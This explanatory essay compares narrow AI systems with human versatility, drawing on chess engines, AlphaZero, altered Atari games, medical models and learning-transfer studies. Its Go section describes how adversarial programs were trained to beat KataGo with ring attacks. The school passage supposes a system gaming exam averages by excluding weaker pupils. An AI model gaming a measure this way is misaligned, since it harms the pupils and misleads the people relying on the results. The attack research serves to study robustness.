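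These figures are unreliable. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives a similar speed for the machine, 11.38 billion operations a second, but this appears to leave out most of the work of its 480 special chess chips. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to about 8 trillion instructions a second to do the same job. Yudkowsky's figure for Rybka looks like the clock speed of its Intel processor, which had four cores that could each carry out several instructions per clock cycle. A generous estimate for the whole processor is 40 billion instructions a second.

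On these revised numbers, Rybka used about 1/200 of Deep Blue's computing power, which strengthens Yudkowsky's point. The 500-point gap is less certain, because Rybka's rating comes from games against other computers, while Deep Blue played few public games, mostly against people.

Deep Blue's designers had already learned that speed was not enough. In their first match against Kasparov, in 1996, the score was level after four games, but he then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu's team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They also added a way to change the weight of each feature in the evaluation function between games, which they used during the match.

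### How AlphaZero learns

Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people, while DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned the rest by playing itself. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same method for all three games, training a separate network for each.

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which guides the search towards promising moves. The other, v, is a prediction of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's settings start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

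Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C(s) × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is a possible move. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took the move, and P is the probability the network gave it. N(s,a) counts the earlier simulations that took the move, and N(s) counts all those that continued from the position. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that have a high probability and have been tried in few simulations, and it shrinks as more simulations take the move.

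C(s) controls the size of the bonus. Its formula is log((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25, so it starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly. The Charles University lecture slides *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) point out that DeepMind gave no experiments to support the constants 19,652 and 1.25.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network predicts the game's result. AlphaZero includes this prediction in the average for every move on the path. It reverses the sign at each ply, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

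If a position has three legal moves and 100 simulations so far, the square root of the simulation count is 10. With the constant C set to 1.25, the bonus for move C in the table is 1.25 × 0.10 × 10 / 3, or 0.42.

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average result Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
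| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The next simulation takes move C, even though C has the lowest probability and the worst results, because two visits are too few to rule it out. Suppose this simulation finds a strong reply to C and returns −0.40. C's average drops to −0.20 and its bonus to 0.31, for a total of 0.11. The simulation after that takes move B.

When the search ends, AlphaZero plays a move. In training it picks at random, with more-visited moves more likely, so that its games vary. It then searches again from the new position, and so on until the game is over and the rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce

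(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.1 for a player who went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. In the second term, p(a) is the network's probability for a move and π(a) is the share of the simulations that took it. If the search in the example had stopped after 100 simulations, the shares would be 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. This term is smallest when the probabilities match the shares, so training would raise the probability of move A from 0.60 towards 0.80. The last term keeps the network's settings small, which makes it less likely to memorise particular games.

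AlphaZero then plays more games with the updated network and repeats the process. The network improves because it learns to imitate the search, which usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The improved network then gives the next search a better starting point. Braun's engine learned in a similar way, and its finished network was rated 1,658 when it just played its most probable move and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move.

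AlphaZero trained for about nine hours at chess, using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the number of training games as 44 million, or about 1,400 a second. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero therefore trained quickly because it played a huge number of games in parallel, not because it learned much from each one.

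After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero was much better at choosing which positions to examine, but it did not necessarily use less computing power, since evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's formula did.

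In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues suggest another reason AlphaZero's search works well with a neural network. A network's predictions contain occasional large errors. Minimax picks out extreme scores, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. AlphaZero averages many predictions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

This kind of training has since become cheap. Braun trained the engine for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43 to rent, and it played only 3.25 million training games. Its rating of 3,251 comes from matches against Stockfish 13, an old version, which Braun limited to a fixed amount of searching. The rating is not directly comparable with those of human players.

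### What the successes have in common

Narrow systems have done best on tasks with a fixed goal, fast and exact feedback, and either a simulator or a large dataset to learn from. Chess meets all three conditions because its rules define a win, determine the result as soon as the game ends, and allow a program to simulate any move.

These conditions do not guarantee success. Chess had them in 1952, when Turing proposed the combination of search and evaluation that Deep Blue later used, but a machine did not beat the world champion in a match until 45 years later. Go had them too, but Plaat recounts that progress came only with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and then with neural networks, which games researchers had widely dismissed as too slow and inaccurate.

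One of Braun's failed experiments shows how much the quality of feedback matters, even in chess. To save computing power, an earlier version of the engine searched less deeply in very long endgames and left most of those positions out of its training. It became bad at turning winning positions into wins, so more games reached the maximum length without a result. For those games, the engine learned from a rough estimate of who was ahead. The estimates were often wrong, which made its play worse and led to still more unfinished games. At the worst point, about 30% of games hit the limit and more than a third of the training positions carried an estimated result. The engine recovered after Braun restored full searches in the endgame and changed several other settings, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

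Protein structure prediction meets the conditions in a less obvious way. The goal is fixed, since a prediction has to match the structure found in the laboratory. Simulating how a protein folds is far too slow to produce millions of examples the way self-play does. But biologists had already spent decades filling a public archive with structures, so AlphaFold's predictions could be compared with known answers immediately. The answers can take years to collect, as long as feedback is fast during training.

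Yudkowsky's 2013 paper repeatedly mentions protein structure prediction as something a self-improving AI might manage on its way to building molecular machines. A narrow system largely solved the problem for single proteins seven years later. A task can therefore seem to need a very powerful general mind when it mostly needs a clear target and enough solved examples.

Breast screening is an intermediate case. Developers have plenty of scans to learn from, but the feedback is slow and inexact, because some cancers are only diagnosed between screenings and some detected tumours would never have caused harm.

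Running a school well meets hardly any of the conditions. People disagree about the goal, since a head teacher has to balance exam results against pupils' happiness, fairness and much else. The effects of a decision may take ten years to appear, and are hard to separate from everything else that happened to the children. Nobody can rerun the year with a different timetable. A narrow system could still be trained to raise exam results, which are easy to measure, but Hsu's warning that chess computers "optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize" would apply. If the easiest way to raise the average were to stop weaker pupils from sitting the exam, the system would learn to recommend that, and the higher average would count as a success.

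## What happens to a narrow system when the task changes?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed that machines do badly outside their frame. Researchers have tested this by training a system on one task, changing the task slightly and measuring how well the system performs. The results mostly support the claim and suggest that the frame is often smaller than the domain. For example, some programs trained to play a game fail at it when an experimenter changes the ball's color.

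### One algorithm, many systems

AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered chess, shogi and Go, but each of the three networks it produced plays only one game. The chess network takes in an 8×8 board and outputs chess moves, so it can't take a Go position as input. MuZero, a successor that DeepMind published in 2020, also learned 57 Atari video games without being given the rules, but it too needed a separate network for each game.

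*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an algorithm that engineers can apply to many tasks and a trained agent that can cope with variations of its own task. AlphaZero has the first kind of generality. Human versatility requires at least the second, since a chess player can learn Go with the same brain and still play chess afterwards.

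### Altered Atari games

An early test used Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a leading learning method of the time, on the ordinary game and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 in a version that was also given which pixels belonged to which objects. The team's own system learned cause-and-effect rules between objects and used them to plan. It scored 36 on the ordinary game and 41 with the raised paddle.

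The comparison is weaker than it looks. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so the size of its drop is unknown. They also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would cope easily. A3C had also been trained on only 200,000 frames of play, a thousandth of what later studies used.

In a more informative experiment, they trained both systems on a version where six colours of brick added a point and two colours subtracted one, with the bad bricks in random places. Then they put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A player who knew which colours added points would aim at the good side, but A3C showed no preference and averaged close to zero, although both systems had trained until they stopped improving.

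Blüml and colleagues filled most of the earlier gaps. They changed Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play, with changes that should make the games easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. Their agents had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play. They recruited people online, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. The final analysis covered 128 people and 15 games.

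The table gives average scores for five of the games. The agent used PPO, a standard learning method.

| Game and change | PPO before | PPO after | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball recoloured red | 391 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| Kangaroo: all enemies removed | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
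| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 238 | 287 |

The agent scored far higher than people on all five original games. After the changes, people with half an hour's experience had a higher average than the agent in four, though the gaps in Breakout and Pong are small enough to be due to chance. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, their score fell by about a third, while the agent's fell by 95%.

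Two features of the experiment favour the human players. They always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. They were also poor players who lost heavily at Pong even before the change, so they had less skill to lose. Neither feature explains why an expert Breakout agent's performance collapses when the ball changes colour.

The damage also depends on the change and the agent. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red did not hurt PPO's performance. An agent trained with another method, IMPALA, still scored 76 with the red paddle and ball, down from 303, and its Pong score fell only from 9 to 6. But it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

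### Learning the wrong cue

Pong shows how such failures arise. The computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on that position. When the opponent stands still, they miss balls that are still visible on the screen.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Training doesn't correct this, because the shortcut works as long as the game stays the same. Shortcuts are also hard to spot from outside. Blüml and colleagues note that maps of the pixels that influence a Pong agent highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so the agent appears to be following the ball.

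The Kangaroo result has a slightly different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey and earns points for punching monkeys on the way. Agents learned to punch monkeys instead of heading for the joey. Without the monkeys, the route was safe, but the PPO agent scored nothing.

Shortcuts matter more in medicine. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured accuracy as the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

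About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the other institution's. A network could therefore do well by identifying where an X-ray came from, and Zech and colleagues found that networks could do this almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking patients by institution alone would have scored 0.861. The 0.931 was therefore inflated, and the network lost less diagnostic skill in Indiana than the fall to 0.815 suggests. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 would still have got less accurate results than it expected.

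That network was a research model, but software in routine use has had similar trouble. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale. When Wong and colleagues tested the program at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, they measured 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis.

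### Beating superhuman Go programs

The Go results are more surprising than the Atari agent's because the game was unchanged, whereas the Atari agent had never seen a red ball. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network for what it would do in any position.

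The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without any search. The attack failed completely once KataGo had a simple rule about when it could pass, so the team trained a second attacker against the corrected program.

In the second attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until a move or so before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour a move on a good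 home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games by hand against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, compared with the two Shin Jinseo received in the 2026 match.

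Several other strong programs share KataGo's weakness. Other players have since used the attack against Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt, among others.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it again won games, 47% of them at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring.

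Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had trained on such positions for much longer. A new ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations a move. They also found an attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations a move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

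Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternately training an attacker and KataGo against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo could handle every earlier attacker, usually with little search, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% at 512 simulations, though only 4% at 4,096.

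Tseng and colleagues' third idea was that the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it might assess whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails on large loops. They therefore trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces positions that neither copy would create.

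The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, and defending against any one known attack takes little. But the defended programs still failed when the ring was slightly different.

### Playing well and having the concept

A beginner who understands when a group of stones can be captured can count the empty points around a group of any shape. Tseng and colleagues say that the variations in their ring attacks hardly affect how hard a person finds it to defend, but KataGo nearly always won against some variations and often lost to others. It seems to have learned a substitute for this understanding that gives the right answer in almost every position strong players reach.

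The test is arguably unfair to KataGo, because no human champion has faced an opponent that could consult a frozen copy of the champion's brain and practise against it for months. People might turn out to have weaknesses as strange as KataGo's if anyone could search for them that way, and optical illusions suggest that some exist. But a person who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for rings in the next game, and could explain the danger to a novice in a minute. KataGo received many thousands of examples and still lost to new versions of the same idea.

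The Go results also make a frame harder to define. Every position in the ring attack is legal, and the rules and goal are the ones KataGo trained on, so it was still within its domain in the ordinary sense of the word. But its frame was the set of positions that self-play tends to produce, and nobody knew the limits of that set until another program searched for them.

### Forgetting the first task

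Engineers can retrain a narrow system when its task changes, but the new training often wipes out the old skill. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and a model with two adjustable weights is enough to show it. Suppose the model's output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and both weights start at 0. In task A the inputs are (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. In task B the inputs are (1, 0) and the correct output is −1.

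Training on task A raises both weights equally, because both contributed to the error, until each is 1 and the output is 2. Training on task B then lowers w₁ from 1 to −1 and leaves the other weight unchanged, because the second input is 0. The model now gets task B exactly right, but on task A it outputs −1 + 1 = 0, the same as before any training.

The model could have solved both tasks with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3. It missed that solution because training on task B didn't penalise mistakes on task A. If training keeps alternating between the two, the remaining error on task A halves with every round (from 2 to 1, then 0.5) and the weights approach the values that solve both. Large networks have billions of weights instead of two, but they forget for the same reason. Their tasks share weights, and training on one task changes those weights without penalising mistakes on the others.

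Kansky and colleagues tested a method called Progressive Networks, which keeps the old skill intact by freezing the old network and attaching a new copy for each new task. The new copy can draw on what the old one learned, but the total number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

### How much the remedies help

The most direct remedy is more varied training. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the altered Atari games, reports that agents trained on the altered versions learned to play them well. The other agents therefore failed because they had never trained on the changes, not because the changes made the games too hard. As with KataGo, though, varied training mainly protects against the variations it covers.

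Finding useful variations can also take a lot of computing power. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Newer methods are designed to automate the search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two of them. MAESTRO chooses the opponent and the environment together for each stage of training, and MADRID searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which an existing agent fails.

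Better inputs help an agent handle some changes. Blüml and colleagues tested an agent that received an outline of each object on the screen instead of its raw colours. It scored 259 at ordinary Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball, and its Pong score dropped only from 19 to 12 when the opponent stopped moving. But in Kangaroo without enemies it fell from 8,425 to 0, like the other agents, because an agent can know where the objects are without knowing which of them matter.

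Training on many tasks at once counters forgetting, because it keeps adjusting the shared weights for every task. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. All of those tasks were in its training, so the figure measures how many tasks one network could learn, not how well it could transfer to new ones.

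The most direct way to try to carry learning over to a new task is to reuse a pretrained network, but in 2017 the gains were modest. When Kansky and colleagues added a wall to the middle of the Breakout screen, a Progressive Network that had already learned the ordinary game still needed considerable training on the modified version.

A more recent attempt, *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), used far more data. The researchers trained a network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, equivalent to about four and a half years of continuous play. The recordings included an on-screen display of the buttons the player was pressing. The researchers then trained the network further on games it had not seen and compared it with networks that started from scratch. Pretraining raised the success rate by up to 52% in relative terms, which would take a network that succeeded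 on 40% of tasks to about 61%.

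## How versatile are human minds?

People are the usual standard of versatility, and narrow systems fall far short of it. People learn an unfamiliar video game from much less experience than most learning programs need, but much of that advantage comes from prior knowledge. Training in one skill seldom improves an unrelated one, and some researchers deny that human intelligence is general at all.

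### Learning an unfamiliar game

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), recruited 127 people online to each play one of four Atari games they had never tried. The players knew which keys to use and had to work out the rest. The team compared them with double DQN, a program that learns a game by trial and error from the pixels on the screen. Within a few minutes, people overtook the score the program reached after 115 hours of play. At Frostbite and Venture they also beat the score it reached after 920 hours, but at Amidar and Stargunner the fully trained program was better.

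In three of the four games, people also took no more than 15 minutes to match an "expert", a DeepMind game tester who had practised each game for two hours. This comparison favours the beginners, because the study plotted each player's best score so far but used the tester's average score. The comparison with the program isn't quite fair either because, as the team points out, people start with a working visual system, while double DQN has to learn to interpret images.

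A larger study, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), used simpler games and found an even bigger gap. In the study, 300 people played 90 games, which they generally finished within 1,000 actions. After that many actions, a program like Double DQN is still pressing buttons more or less at random. The study measured efficiency by combining how many levels a player completed with how few actions that took. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

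People vary a good deal. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median player solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, while double DQN completed no levels. But in one of these games, which required players to test combinations of objects systematically, only a quarter of players did so efficiently, and 40% made very little progress.

### Experience and time

Learning speed can mean how much experience a learner needs or how long the learning takes. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) report both in *PlayTrain*. They gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight games, then trained programs on the same games with two standard methods, PPO and IMPALA. At least one of the methods reached the average human score in six of the games. PPO matched people at a clone of Flappy Bird after a million steps (frames of the game), while IMPALA needed 81 million to match them at CoinRun.

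If the games ran at the usual 60 frames a second for the human players, their 100 seconds of play amounted to 6,000 steps, and IMPALA needed about 13,500 times as much experience at CoinRun. But the software runs thousands of copies of a game at once, and IMPALA typically trained on about 350,000 steps a second using four powerful graphics processors. At that rate, 81 million steps take about four minutes, only two or three times as long as the people played. The human standard was also low, since it was the average score of beginners in their first 100 seconds.

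AI programs need far more games than people do to learn Go and chess, but much less time. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that AlphaGo had learned from at least 100 million games before it played Lee Sedol, who had probably played about 50,000 in his life. That comparison leaves out the games Lee studied without playing them and the centuries of Go theory his teachers passed on. AlphaZero played its 44 million games of chess in only nine hours, while a human champion takes years to learn. Plaat therefore describes AlphaZero as a much faster learner than human champions, but lists the huge number of examples such programs need as one of the main obstacles to more general AI.

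The measure that matters depends on the task. If a task can be simulated, a program can get more experience by running on more computers. But a doctor learning to treat a rare disease has few patients to learn from, and each takes months to recover.

Some programs now learn Atari games from much less play. A standard test gives a program about two hours on each of 26 games and converts its scores with the formula

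(A − R) / (H − R)

where A is the program's score, R is the score from random play and H is the average score of human players. Random play therefore gets 0 and the human standard is 1. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human standard on both the mean (1.90) and the median (1.16). Its successor, described in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), reached 2.43 and 1.29.

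A few games with very high scores pull these means up. The program in *DyMoDreamer* (2025) had a mean of 1.57 but a median of 0.71, so it scored below the human standard on at least half of the games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reported that no program had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

Some of the faster programs' speed may also come from years of tuning on Atari. In *Reason to Play*, Csaba, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested EfficientZero V2 on unfamiliar grid-based games, where it needed orders of magnitude more experience than people did.

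### What players already know

Human players know a lot about the world before they start playing. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps. In the simplest game, a robot has to climb ladders to a princess while avoiding fire and an angry pink creature. Forty people given no instructions finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. A learning program designed to seek out novelty needed about four million actions, which would take 22 hours at the human pace. When the researchers redrew the game with meaningless textures, another forty people needed 6,500 actions, while the program still needed about four million.

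The team then built a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, and disguised it in several ways. The rules and the shortest route never changed. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
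| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The 20-minute average for the last version probably understates its difficulty, because many people gave up before finishing. To discourage quitting, the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

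To check whether the disguised games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained the program on similarly disguised versions of the simpler game. Most disguises made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to its type of network having a built-in assumption that such things look alike.

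The 2017 Atari study seems to contradict these results. When the researchers blurred the birds and fish in Frostbite, beginners did no worse in their first game, averaging 417 points versus 356 with the normal picture. But players could still see that the blurred shapes were objects. Knowing what the objects were did not help much anyway, because the birds in Frostbite push the player around, which real birds cannot do. In the platform game, by contrast, players can work out the goal from seeing a key and a door. Both studies suggest that the most useful knowledge is very general, such as the expectation that anything that stands out is worth investigating. Decoy blocks violate that expectation, and they slowed people down much more than plain blocks did.

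The same knowledge can mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in plain view and hid rewards in the empty space around her. All 30 players headed straight for the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

If prior knowledge explains the human advantage, a program built with similar knowledge should learn about as quickly. The 2021 study tested this with a program called EMPA, which has built-in assumptions that the world contains objects, that contact between objects has effects, and that some objects have goals. EMPA generates possible rules for a game, plans actions to test them, and revises them. On 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was between one-tenth and ten times the human average. This result is less impressive because Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA a list of objects instead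 of raw pixels. EMPA also expressed its possible rules in a version of the language the games' designers had used to write the actual rules, so it started closer to the answer than any human player.

People can also learn from instructions and from watching others. In the 2017 study, Tsividis and colleagues let some beginners read Frostbite's instruction manual, which Double DQN can't use. These beginners averaged 1,848 points in their first game, about five times as many as beginners who had not read it. Others watched an 86-second video of a competent player and averaged 1,144.

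Large language models can apply knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing to any new game. But Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues wrote that a language model facing an unfamiliar game would meet "almost certain failure", according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. That is no longer true of the best models. Csaba and colleagues gave eight of them text descriptions of grid-based games with hidden rules, and the models typically needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. People still solved more levels, 75% against 65% for the best model, although they played inside a brain scanner with 60 seconds per level. The models had no such time limit, and their instructions included hints about how games of this kind work.

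*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games whose rules defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The top human score, averaged over each game's best attempt, was 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the top three human players averaged only 79.1. Across all attempts, Claude scored 61.0 and the top player 53.5. So although people learn much faster than programs that start from nothing, their lead over the best language models is small and may apply only to exceptional players.

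### Does skill in one field carry over to another?

The game studies measure how quickly people learn something new. Transfer is a different ability, and people look much less capable in the classic experiments on it.

In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published *Analogical Problem Solving*, which used a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

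Some of Gick and Holyoak's students first memorised three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads to it would explode under a large force. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 92% of the students solved it. Without that hint, only 20% solved it, although all of them had memorised the answer in another form a few minutes earlier.

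Fewer than 30 students took part in that experiment, so the percentages are rough. Later experiments with more people found a smaller but still large gap: about 30% solved the problem unprompted, and about 75% solved it after the hint. Most people could use the fortress story once they were told it was relevant, but most did not notice this on their own. They noticed more often if they had compared two stories with the same underlying plan, which presumably helped them separate the plan from details like soldiers and roads.

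Human minds can clearly make connections like the one in Yudkowsky's example of the engineer who combines a beehive and a beaver dam, but the experiments suggest that most people who had seen both would not make it unless someone told them to look. Broad knowledge makes far transfer possible but does not ensure it.

Practice can also produce a skill almost as narrow as a chess program's. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who spent about 230 hours learning to repeat strings of random digits. The student's limit rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because the student treated groups of digits as running times. The limit for letters was still about six.

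Many parents and schools hope that training in chess, music or memory will sharpen the mind in general. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of earlier studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. They found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation in mathematics and other abilities, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies had compared chess with another new activity, so the gain could have come from novelty or extra attention. Also in 2016, researchers reported a trial in 100 English primary schools, about half of which gave pupils weekly chess lessons for a school year. A year after the lessons ended, those pupils were no better at mathematics than the others.

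The findings on music lessons and memory training are similar. In 2020, Sala and Gobet pooled studies of music lessons and found that the benefits to children's other abilities were close to zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group another activity. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data and argued that a small benefit remains. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons of memory training. Trainees improved at tasks like the ones they had practised but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic.

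Ordinary schooling seems to be an exception, but its effect on IQ scores could come from many near transfers rather than any far one. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. School trains many abilities for thousands of hours, including some that IQ tests measure directly.

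People readily learn new fields, but skill in one field seldom helps much in another. Someone who is good at both chess and running a business has usually learned each separately, drawing on the same base of reading, arithmetic, everyday knowledge about objects and people, and the ability to follow an explanation. A chess engine has no such base and cannot learn a second field at all. Humans therefore differ from narrow systems mainly in their ability to learn new fields, and much less in their ability to transfer skills between them.

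### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is. One of them, Yann LeCun, had put the case more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of moves. Demis Hassabis responded that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

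Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is part of the case against human generality. Some tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are very hard for machines, while some that people find hard, such as chess and calculus, turned out to be comparatively easy for machines. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve. Walking feels simple only because human brains are highly specialised for it. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people mistake their own specialities for the whole range of possible tasks.

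The paradox is good evidence that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty in general. It doesn't show that people can do only what they evolved to do. Millions of teenagers learn calculus, though their ancestors didn't need it to survive. Hassabis similarly found it "amazing" that people could have invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. It is hard to say what that limit excludes if the range includes designing airliners.

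A more mathematical argument uses the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For a similar example in prediction, suppose a learner has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to guess the next one. If every sequence of four digits is equally likely, then 1110 is as likely as 1111. A learner who expects the pattern to continue is therefore right half the time, the same as one who expects it to break, and would have an advantage only in a world that has patterns.

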